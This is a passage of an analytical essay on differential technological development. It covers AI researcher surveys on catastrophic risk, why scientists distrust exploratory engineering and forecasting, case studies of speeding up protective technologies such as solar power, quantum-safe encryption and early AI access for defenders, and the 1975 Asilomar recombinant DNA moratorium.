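Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about AI safety. Reading a short passage that Field provided barely changed respondents' opinions. Only about 10% of the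 people he contacted took part, and most of the participating safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which he did the study.

The longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table compares the two most recent surveys. The 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

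| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 72% |
| Most optimistic if AI progresses faster than now | 38% | 34% |
| Most optimistic if it continues at the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Most optimistic if it progresses more slowly | 35% | 34% |
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 5% | 10% |

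These researchers therefore widely support DTD's aim of speeding up protective technologies, but they are divided over slowing others down. But wanting more safety research is a weaker position than wanting to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2023, just over half of the respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, yet respondents generally did not think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

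Some researchers object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways and got similar answers each time. This shows that the exact wording mattered little to the people who replied, but not how many others declined for Dietterich's reason.

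Researchers answer differently when the question is open-ended. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry about AI. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or unemployment.

Forecasting itself has gained some acceptance in academic research, at least among people who study AI risk, who are not typical scientists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study with 272 specialists in AI risk, at least 102 of whom worked at universities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of scientists wrote for governments, includes forecasts alongside laboratory results. It cites a pilot study on whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Forecasting experts gave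 this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%.

The claim that the methods are foreign to scientists is therefore too broad. Scientists know about dual use, and many accept that AI could be catastrophic, though many are unfamiliar with the specialised language of AI safety. Their opinion of exploratory engineering, and of DTD as a principle, is known only from individual disputes such as the one over nanotechnology.

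### Judging things that do not exist

The most common explanation is that scientists rely on experiments, and nobody can experiment on a machine that does not exist. The computer scientist Nick Szabo made this case early, in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), when he answered people who asked why nanotechnology enthusiasts were "just talking" about their machines and not building them. He thought they were mistaking the work for ordinary engineering. He also admitted that the work had been slow to catch on, and that its resemblance to science fiction gave it a poor reputation.

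Szabo wrote business plans for projects such as mining gold on Mars to find out which future industries might make economic sense. People mistook these plans for real proposals and wished him luck finding investors, although he was not looking for any.

Drexler explains the difference in *Radical Abundance* (2013) by contrasting inquiry with design. In inquiry, a scientist measures a physical thing to produce a description, while in design an engineer starts with a description and produces a physical thing. Failure also has different consequences. One reliable experiment can refute a theory that has passed a hundred earlier tests, but one successful flight proves that an aeroplane can fly, even if a hundred earlier models crashed.

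An exploratory engineer designs and describes a system but does not build it. The result can look like an untested theory to a scientist and an unfinished project to an engineer.

Phoenix, himself a supporter of molecular manufacturing, says his side made "half an error" in spending two decades asking scientists either to criticise its work or to accept it. A scientist can find a mistake in a calculation, but scientific practice gives her no way to accept an applied result that nobody has verified, so if she finds no mistake, she has nothing to announce. Supporters may mistake her silence for hostility, but it is the normal response to an untested claim.

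Forecasts based on trends meet similar distrust. One of Field's respondents complained that the passage they had read relied on naive extrapolation from a graph, saying, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The respondent pointed out that Moore's law, if it continued, would eventually require transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any particle.

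At a doubling every two years, that would take about 350 years, much longer than most forecasters look ahead. But if all the progress came from shrinking, the limit would come sooner, because a part 10 nanometres long would reach the size of a single atom after about 11 doublings, or a little over 20 years. The respondent was therefore right to ask where a trend must stop. Trends are still useful, since Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed that cost trends can be used to predict both future costs and the likely size of the error.

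Field also cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes two ways of thinking about AI safety. People who take what he calls the engineering approach start from faults in existing systems and expect some of those faults to get worse. People who take the philosophy approach reason about very advanced systems and consider thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. A researcher used to the first approach may reject conclusions from the second without disputing any particular step of the argument.

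Scientists do accept some results that no experiment can yet confirm. Szabo compares exploratory engineering to theoretical computer science, which starts from an abstract computer and works out what any computer could do. Cryptographers believed Shor's proof and began to replace their ciphers without waiting for a quantum computer. But other mathematicians could check every step of that proof, whereas no reader can check all the thousands of approximations about friction, heat and chemical reactions behind a design for a molecular factory. Exploratory engineering may therefore seem foreign more because it is hard to verify than because the machines do not exist.

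### Rewards and reputation

Academic careers also give scientists little reason to do this kind of work. A researcher who has six years to earn a permanent post gains little from a forecast that nobody can check for 20 years. An exploratory design may take years of calculation and produce no measurement, patent or product.

There is little direct evidence of how journals and funders treat such work, but there is some on how they treat unusual research. In a 2016 experiment, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers each evaluate 15 proposals, and the more novel proposals received lower scores. In 2017 Jian Wang and colleagues found that papers combining earlier work in new ways tended to appear in less prestigious journals, although they were more likely to become highly cited in the long run. These findings make it plausible that work further from the mainstream does worse,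 but neither study tested this, because both examined novelty within established science.

Journals have published some work of this kind. Drexler's 1981 paper on protein design appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard's article on AI agents appeared in a leading computing magazine, though in its opinion section. An exploratory argument probably has a better chance of being published when it contains a result that reviewers in an existing field can judge.

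Speculation can also damage a scientist's reputation, as AI researchers learned. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Disappointment with such predictions contributed to the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, links this history to the attitude of the author's colleagues. The author recalls a meeting between academics and futurists at which a stranger opened the conversation by asking when the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities) would happen. The futurists based their opinions on very abstract frameworks. The academics disliked such speculation because their field had come to value rigorous results over predictions after the AI winters.

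This is one person's account, but interviews provide some support. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading AI scientists in 2025, found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the scientists at leading AI companies. Academic caution could explain the difference, but so could company researchers' earlier access to new systems, or the fact that their employers benefit from high expectations. The sample is too small to separate these explanations.

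Exploratory engineering's associations may also put scientists off. Szabo recommended it partly to people deciding whether to have their bodies frozen after death, since it could help them judge whether future machines might repair the damage. A chemist who knew of the method mainly through such plans might avoid it without reading the calculations.

### The paper that changed its name

In 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues released a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) on DTD, which they called "differential technology development". They wrote that people had already discussed the idea fairly widely, but "within a limited community". As far as they knew, theirs was the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively, 20 years after Bostrom proposed it. They wanted to make it accessible to other researchers and to policymakers.

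They considered other names, including "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress", but kept the old term because they thought it best connected the paper to research on responsible innovation.

Sandbrink and the same four co-authors published the article in *Science and Public Policy* in 2024 as "Risk-sensitive innovation". They make the same recommendation in the abstract, but "differential technological development" is now only one of the keywords.

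There seems to be no public explanation for the change of name, so it does not prove that the original term put academics off. A reviewer may have asked for the change, or the authors may have preferred the new name. The idea did pass peer review in a policy journal, but readers who search titles only for the old name will miss the main academic article on it.

### Who should choose what scientists study?

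DTD asks researchers to let concerns about society influence what they study, and scientists have argued about this since before the Second World War. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued for planned science. Governments and companies already directed much research, often towards war or profit, so he thought society might as well direct it towards human needs. Bernal was also willing to speculate, and in 1929 he described a spherical settlement in space, an idea Gerard O'Neill later developed for his colonies.

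The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi helped found a society in 1940 to oppose this kind of planning. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), he wrote that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," and he explained why with a jigsaw puzzle. Suppose many people want to finish a huge puzzle quickly. If each takes a share of the pieces and works alone, they will make little progress, because few pieces in any one share fit together. If a leader assigns every task, the group can do no more than the leader can plan. They will finish fastest if they work in sight of one another, so that each time someone adds a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists coordinate in the same way when they publish results and respond to one another's work.

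Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee the practical uses of a discovery. He recalled appearing on a BBC programme with Bertrand Russell in January 1945. When someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

The story is weaker support than it seems, because by January 1945 many thousands of people were working on the bomb in secret, and its use was unpredictable only to people outside the project. The jigsaw puzzle analogy also leaves out dangerous discoveries. Polanyi shows how scientists can make discoveries quickly, but a supporter of DTD wants to know whether they should delay some of them. A foundation that pays for more work on vaccines still lets scientists decide how to do it, which is very different from the central planning Polanyi opposed.

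Vannevar Bush made the best-known American case for scientific autonomy in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to President Truman. He wrote that scientific progress comes from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". Yet Bush had spent the war running the agency that organised American military research, including work on radar, so he knew that directed research could succeed. He accepted that governments may choose broad aims as long as scientists choose the problems, and the national foundation he proposed would have had separate divisions for medicine and defence.

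The AAAS survey suggests that this preference persists. Most respondents wanted their own professional societies to write a code of conduct against misuse, while only a minority supported more federal oversight. They were also more willing to accept limits on access to dangerous organisms than controls on knowledge. Scientists themselves have called for restraint in genetic engineering and, more recently, mirror life. The desire for autonomy therefore better explains why scientists resist steering by outsiders than why they might resist any steering at all. It has little to do with exploratory engineering, which doesn't require anyone to stop their work.

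### Knowing a field and forecasting it

People naturally ask scientists when a technology in their field will arrive. A scientist who knows how it works is not necessarily good at predicting when others will build it, because the date also depends on money, politics and demand.

The best-known evidence is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They did hardly better within their specialism than outside it, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat most of them. These forecasts were not about technology, and in Tetlock's later study specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. But Wise's check of American predictions about technology from 1890 to 1940 also found no benefit from expertise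 in the specific field.

Grace and colleagues cite Tetlock's book and describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The answers support this description. When the survey gave a probability and asked for a year, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years. When it gave a year and asked for a probability, their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations, although an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast and worked one out from the question they were asked.

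Skilled forecasters and field experts can also reach different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave an even chance by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, so neither group's forecasts have consistently been the faster ones. It is too early to score the newer forecasts.

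The physicist Ernest Rutherford is the standard example of an expert who misjudged his own field. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

Rutherford was right that the experiments he was discussing were a hopeless way to produce power. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms with a beam of protons. Each successful hit released about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 70 times the energy of a proton accelerated through 250,000 volts. But at that voltage only about one proton in a billion had any effect, so the reactions released less than a ten-millionth of the energy put into the beam.

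Rutherford made a sound calculation that particle beams could not produce useful power from atoms, but he wrongly extended it to every method. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more atoms. Nobody then knew of an element that would do this, and chemists in Berlin did not discover the splitting of uranium until December 1938. In 1933 a careful scientist could have concluded that beams would fail and that nobody yet knew whether another method would work.

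Bush made a similar error in December 1945, when he told a Senate committee that an accurate intercontinental rocket was a very long way off. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957.

Being bad at forecasting does not by itself explain why scientists would find it foreign, since people can happily do things they do badly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reproduces a letter asking highly cited AI researchers to complete a survey, "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The organisers clearly expected some of them to doubt that such forecasts were worth making. That doubt is reasonable, but it should also make scientists cautious about declaring that something will never happen.

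### Similar work that scientists accept

Scientists and engineers routinely plan for technologies that do not exist. From the 1990s until 2016, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that covered about the next 15 years. Engineers listed the requirements for future chips in tables and coloured an entry red if nobody yet knew how to meet that requirement in manufacturing. The roadmaps combined forecasting with backcasting, and the red entries showed researchers where solutions were needed.

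Space scientists do something close to exploratory engineering. In 1993 a group proposed that the European Space Agency detect gravitational waves with lasers between spacecraft millions of kilometres apart. The agency launched a smaller spacecraft to test one of the hardest parts of the mission, keeping a metal cube in almost perfect free fall. It approved construction of the full mission, called LISA, in 2024 and plans to launch it in 2035. Many scientists spent much of their careers working on the instrument before anyone could build it.

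Climate scientists use scenarios to calculate how much the planet would warm if emissions followed a certain path, without predicting that they will. In 1994 Szabo called the theories behind climate and population projections "far more dubious" than the physics behind nanotechnology. The climate part of his claim has held up poorly. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

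These examples suggest that scientists accept some studies of things that do not exist. In each case, people could check part of the work within a few years. Chip engineers revised their roadmap regularly, LISA's designers could test components, and climate scientists can compare their projections with each year's temperature records. Established organisations also paid for the work and published it. Exploratory engineering on molecular factories has had far fewer opportunities for such checks and far less institutional support.

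### Distrust that supporters have earned

Some of scientists' distrust is a fair response to bad forecasts, such as some supporters' view that molecular fabricators could plausibly arrive by the mid-2010s. Drexler's careful calculations also appeared alongside predictions about economics and war that even Robin Hanson, an admirer, called wishful. Scientists who notice those predictions first may not go on to read the calculations.

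AI forecasters have a reputation for always placing human-level AI at a comfortable distance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a historical tendency to place it 15 to 25 years away, and leaves open whether recent surveys continue that tendency or reflect real progress. The AI Impacts surveys do not fit the pattern well so far. According to Portfolio, respondents in 2016 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. By 2024 that estimate had fallen to 18 years, whereas it would have stayed at 45 if the predicted date had simply moved back each year. Since 18 years is within the traditional range, though, the next few surveys will be a better test. If the old tendency has returned, the predicted date will start to move back by about a year every year.

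Caution also has drawbacks. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* notes that the lesson from AI has recently changed, and that some approaches work much better than researchers might have expected. Scientists who learned to distrust forecasts because early ones overestimated progress may be slow to notice when later ones underestimate it.

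## Does deliberately speeding up protective technology work?

Scientists who distrust long-range forecasts may still work on a protective technology if someone pays them to, or if a change in prices makes it profitable. The half of differential technological development (DTD) that speeds up technology depends on scientists responding to these incentives and on people using what the scientists produce.

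### Redirecting research with prices, rules and grants

Directed technical change is economists' term for the way prices, rules and subsidies influence which technologies people invent. One of the most detailed studies of it, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016), counted car patents held by 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. It compared patents on "clean" technologies (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) with patents on "dirty" ones (internal combustion engines). To leave out minor inventions, it included only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan.

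"Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change" tests whether expensive fuel leads to more clean inventions. Fuel prices also move with the world economy, which affects invention in other ways, so the study uses a separate fuel price for each company. This price gives most weight to the countries where the company took out patents before 1986, which were probably its main markets. A rise in American fuel tax therefore counts for more at a company that sells mostly to Americans.

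In their model, the expected number of patents N depends on the fuel price P:

N = A × P^β

A stands for everything else, such as the company's earlier patents. The estimate of β is about 0.97 for clean patents and −0.57 for dirty ones, so a 10% higher fuel price goes with about 10% more clean patents and 5–6% fewer dirty ones. The estimate for clean patents is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 2% to 18% more patents for the same price difference.

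Companies also tend to continue the kind of research they have done before. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents caught up with the dirty stock only well after 2030. With a permanent 40% rise in fuel prices, it caught up in 2020. This tendency at first holds clean technology back, because the dirty stock is larger, but helps it once clean research has grown. This is a reason to start speeding up a protective technology early.

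The study has several limits. An alternative statistical method found an effect on clean patents only a fifth as large, which could easily have been zero, although Aghion and colleagues doubt that the method suits their data. When they used fuel taxes instead of full prices, a 10% higher tax was associated with only about 4% more clean patents. Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents. The subsidies were associated with more patents on fuel-efficient petrol and diesel engines, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency.

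Later data gave a partly different result. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2021) found that from 2000 to 2016, emission standards for new cars strongly increased clean patents, especially on electric and hydrogen vehicles. Fuel taxes also seemed to help, but fuel prices before tax did not. Governments announce standards years in advance, and a strict one leaves carmakers little choice but to invent something new. The paper found no sign that standards or taxes reduced dirty invention, so a policy can speed up a substitute without slowing the technology it is meant to replace.

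Grants can redirect academic scientists, but it takes a lot of money to make a scientist change direction even slightly. Myers (2020) found this in *The Elasticity of Science*, a study of US National Institutes of Health grants for research on chosen topics. The extra cost may be worth paying, because more productive scientists apply for these grants. On a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2019), Myers explained that he compared equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed only because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the funder's aims, but both effects faded after four to five years.

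Sandberg thinks academic research follows funding readily, "perhaps too readily". Myers's results suggest that it also gradually returns to earlier topics when the funding stops, so a foundation that wants a lasting field of research on air filters, for example, probably has to fund it for longer than one grant lasts.

### Solar power

Governments have promoted solar power as a substitute for other fuels since the 1970s. At first they worried mainly about running out of fossil fuels, but pollution and climate change later became strong motives. Engineers at Bell Labs had demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, but it was so expensive that satellites were its first important use.

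| Start | Country | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Japan | The Sunshine Project pays for research after the oil crisis |
| 1975 | United States | A government laboratory funds better modules and buys test batches, aiming for 50 cents a watt by 1986 |
| 1994 | Japan | The government pays part of the cost of home rooftop systems, at first about half |
| 2000 | Germany | Grid companies must buy solar electricity at a fixed high price for 20 years |
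| 2011 | China | The government sets a guaranteed national price for solar electricity |

The American programme missed its target by a wide margin, and the Reagan administration cut solar research heavily in the 1980s. Japan continued to support solar, and then Germany created a much larger market. In 2000, Germany guaranteed solar producers about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Customers covered the difference through a charge on their bills. Manufacturers built large factories to meet the demand, many of them in China.

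Manuel Frondel and his colleagues, economists who criticised the policy, estimated the extra cost of the German solar modules installed up to 2010 at more than €50 billion. Germany also lost much of the industry it had paid to create. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules fell by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments, as the experience curve implies. World solar capacity grew almost 1,000-fold between 2000 and 2022, which is nearly ten doublings, and ten doublings at that rate would cut the price by 89%. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, already below Farmer and Lafond's median forecast of 15 cents for 2030. But some of that drop came from a glut, and many manufacturers were losing money.

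Solar technology would have made some progress without subsidies, since satellites and remote buildings needed solar cells. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012. Their figure comes from a model of what makes modules cheaper, so it is less certain than an experimental result. Still, it seems unlikely that other buyers would have bought so many modules at 2000 prices without subsidies.

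Solar power is therefore strong evidence that governments can speed up a substitute technology, but weaker evidence that doing so reduces the danger in time. In 2024, 50 years after the Sunshine Project began, solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record high. Emissions would presumably have been higher without the panels.

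### Quantum-safe encryption

When NIST, the US standards agency, sought ciphers that a quantum computer could not break, it could start from one that Robert McEliece had published in 1978, 16 years before Shor showed that such ciphers would be needed. It still lacked a cipher that experts had tested thoroughly and that everyone agreed to use.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST invites proposals |
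| November 2017 | Researchers submit 82 designs |
| July 2022 | NIST chooses four of them |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three finished standards |
| March 2025 | NIST chooses a fifth design as a backup, with a standard planned for 2027 |
| 2035 | Deadline for ending use of the old ciphers under NIST's standards |

NIST's competition took years because researchers needed time to attack one another's designs. In early 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two researchers in Belgium broke another design, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both designs had survived more than four years of scrutiny. If NIST had set a standard in 2018, it might have chosen one of them, so a protective technology can also be adopted too early.

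Adoption depends on what the cipher does. Replacing the ciphers that let two computers agree on a secret key is urgent, because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Google turned on quantum-safe key agreement by default in Chrome in 2024. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, reported that by October 2025 more than half of the human traffic it handled used this method, up from about 2% in early 2024. Browsers usually combine the old and new methods, so an attacker has to break both.

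The other main use is digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine. Progress has been much slower here, and in late 2025 hardly any public websites used quantum-safe signatures. One of NIST's new signatures takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older kind, and opening a secure web page involves several. Replacing signatures is also less urgent, because an attacker cannot forge one until a suitable quantum computer exists.

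Web traffic changed quickly because a few companies control most browsers and large servers. A hospital or power company has to find old ciphers in thousands of separate devices, some of which it cannot update. In 2024 the White House estimated that replacing these ciphers across the US government's civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, made a broader case for speeding up defensive technology in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology in general to advance faster. Buterin called his position "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*,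 sees it as combining ideas that people often think conflict.

Buterin wants to develop defences faster against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. His examples include air filtering, secure software and systems that let users with opposing views add corrections to misleading posts. He argues that people stay freer where defence is easy, and points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it remain independent and govern itself locally.

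Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly over central control. He sees extensive surveillance and global governance, both of which Bostrom considered in 2019, as dangers in themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, summarises his view as a warning that both new technologies and the response to them could lead to disaster. He would therefore reject some technologies that count as protective under DTD, such as mass surveillance.

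In January 2025 Buterin published a follow-up, again favouring defences that do not depend on central authorities, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*. He also considered stronger measures against AI risk. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) lists two: legal liability for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. Under the pause, large AI computers would need regular permission from several international bodies, which could authorise either all the computers or none.

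This would prevent those bodies from favouring one company or country, but it would still put the world's largest computers under central control. Buterin intended it as a fallback if liability was not enough. His need for a fallback suggests that decentralised defence may be inadequate when a single failure would be fatal. His approach is more convincing for dangers such as ordinary computer crime, where defenders can learn from attacks and recover.

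### What governments and funders are paying for

IFP applies similar ideas in *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed projects that would use AI to advance science and security. It criticises DTD for considering only risk and leaving out benefits, such as the millions of lives a year that new vaccines for malaria, tuberculosis and other diseases could save. It also advises against building every defence as soon as possible. For example, proving mathematically that all the software in power grids and hospitals is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI could make it affordable. Until then, governments could speed up their software purchasing. These are mostly proposals, and IFP is still looking for people to build them.

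80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people found start-ups, launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay. There seems to be no public evidence yet that the programme's companies have reduced any particular risk.

Biological defence provides the most impressive result. In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed committed roughly $18 billion to vaccines and treatments for Covid-19. IFP credits it with producing an mRNA vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. The programme deserves only part of the credit, because scientists had already worked on mRNA for decades, and Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first to be authorised, took no American money for development, although it had an advance order worth almost $2 billion.

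Sandberg warns against generalising from the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which probably saved a decade or more but had a superpower's budget and were driven by an arms race. Warp Speed was also an emergency programme, and support for mRNA vaccines did not last. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million.

Smaller projects have also produced results. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for parts of dangerous organisms or toxins. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that this software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. The software gives no protection when a supplier does not screen its orders.

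The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The winning team received $4 million, and the finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. Attackers can also use at least the part that finds flaws.

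Research on preventing AI from causing harm remains small by comparison. IFP estimates that it accounts for about 2% of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year in funding.

### Giving defenders early access to AI

AI companies have begun giving defenders their strongest models before other people can use them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software. OpenAI had started a programme for vetted security researchers in February, with $10 million in credits.

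Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new model can find 80 of them. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers can use all 80 until somebody repairs them. If defenders get it three months earlier and repair 60, attackers with the same model can use only the remaining 20. The head start helps only through repairs made before attackers get the model or an equally good one.

Anthropic said its model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. But when it announced this, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them. At that rate, attackers in the example would still have 79 flaws to use. The companies also reported how many flaws the models found, which is easier to count than how many attacks they prevented.

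### Building a defence that people will use

A wider objection to DTD is that people may build protective tools and then not use them. Slow repairs are one example, and the American military's resistance to coded locks on nuclear weapons is another. Sandberg adds that safety features often do little if engineers add them late, because the rest of the design already works against them.

IFP expects this problem to be worse in biology than in computing. Software developers can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but installing germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in public buildings takes years, and an epidemic could spread around the world in weeks. IFP therefore recommends restricting some dangerous biological tools as well as speeding up defences. It also suggests using early tests of AI models as a warning, so that governments can stockpile protective equipment before a dangerous ability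 becomes widespread.

The most widely adopted defences require little effort from the people they protect. Most Chrome users, for example, never knew that their encryption had changed. A funder could therefore pay for installation, training and maintenance, even though inventing something new attracts more attention.

### Does protection encourage people to take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that laws requiring seat belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

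The more effective a defence is, the more extra risk-taking it would take to cancel its benefit. If a defence prevents a share r of the harm from each risky act, people would have to take 1/(1 − r) times as many risks to bring total harm back to its original level. That is five times as many for a defence that prevents 80% of the harm, but only 25% more for one that prevents 20%. Weak defences that people believe to be strong are therefore the most worrying.

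The behaviour of laboratories and AI companies is harder to predict. A laboratory with a good vaccine might attempt more dangerous experiments, and a company might release a powerful model sooner because defenders have already had access to it. Drivers' behaviour is only a rough guide to either case, and there are no statistics on catastrophes that have not happened.

### Would the money have come anyway?

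A funder often pays for something that another funder or a company would have paid for later, so its money only makes that thing happen sooner. In the earlier example of a ten-year gap with a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, bringing the defence forward by two years lowers the total chance from 9.6% to 7.7%. If someone else would have provided the money six months later, the funder brings the defence forward by only six months, and the chance falls only to 9.1%.

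Myers measured this difference by comparing similar proposals and found that some grants change what scientists study. No such comparison is possible for Warp Speed or Project Glasswing. Software companies already had good reasons to repair their products, so they would have made some of the repairs anyway.

Funding probably makes the most difference where nobody can earn much from the result. IFP points to treatments that cannot be patented and research whose benefits everyone shares, and Sandberg considers it a good sign if a project is unglamorous. A browser company will pay to protect its customers' traffic but has no reason to pay for masks that a hospital may need in 20 years.

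## Have attempts to hold research back worked?

One funder can start a protective project, but holding back a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone to cooperate. Scientists and governments have repeatedly tried to hold such technologies back since the 1970s, with mixed results.

A halt to research can end in delay, redirection or abandonment, and people often confuse the three. In a delay, researchers do the same work later. In redirection, they pursue the same aim with a different method or funder. In abandonment, they give up the work for good, although an observer can confirm only that nobody has resumed it yet.

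### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use the technique to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of experiment until they could discuss the risks.

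About 140 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. For riskier experiments they would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules in June 1976 and began to relax them within three years because the feared accidents had not happened.

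Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. It delayed the research it covered by seven months, or nearly two years counting the wait for NIH's rules, and redirected researchers towards safer methods. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Berg had several advantages that later campaigners lacked. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the leading researchers had signed the letter, and everyone expected the halt to be short. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will wait while they work out precautions, but we can learn little from it about whether they would give up a promising field.

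### Gain-of-function research

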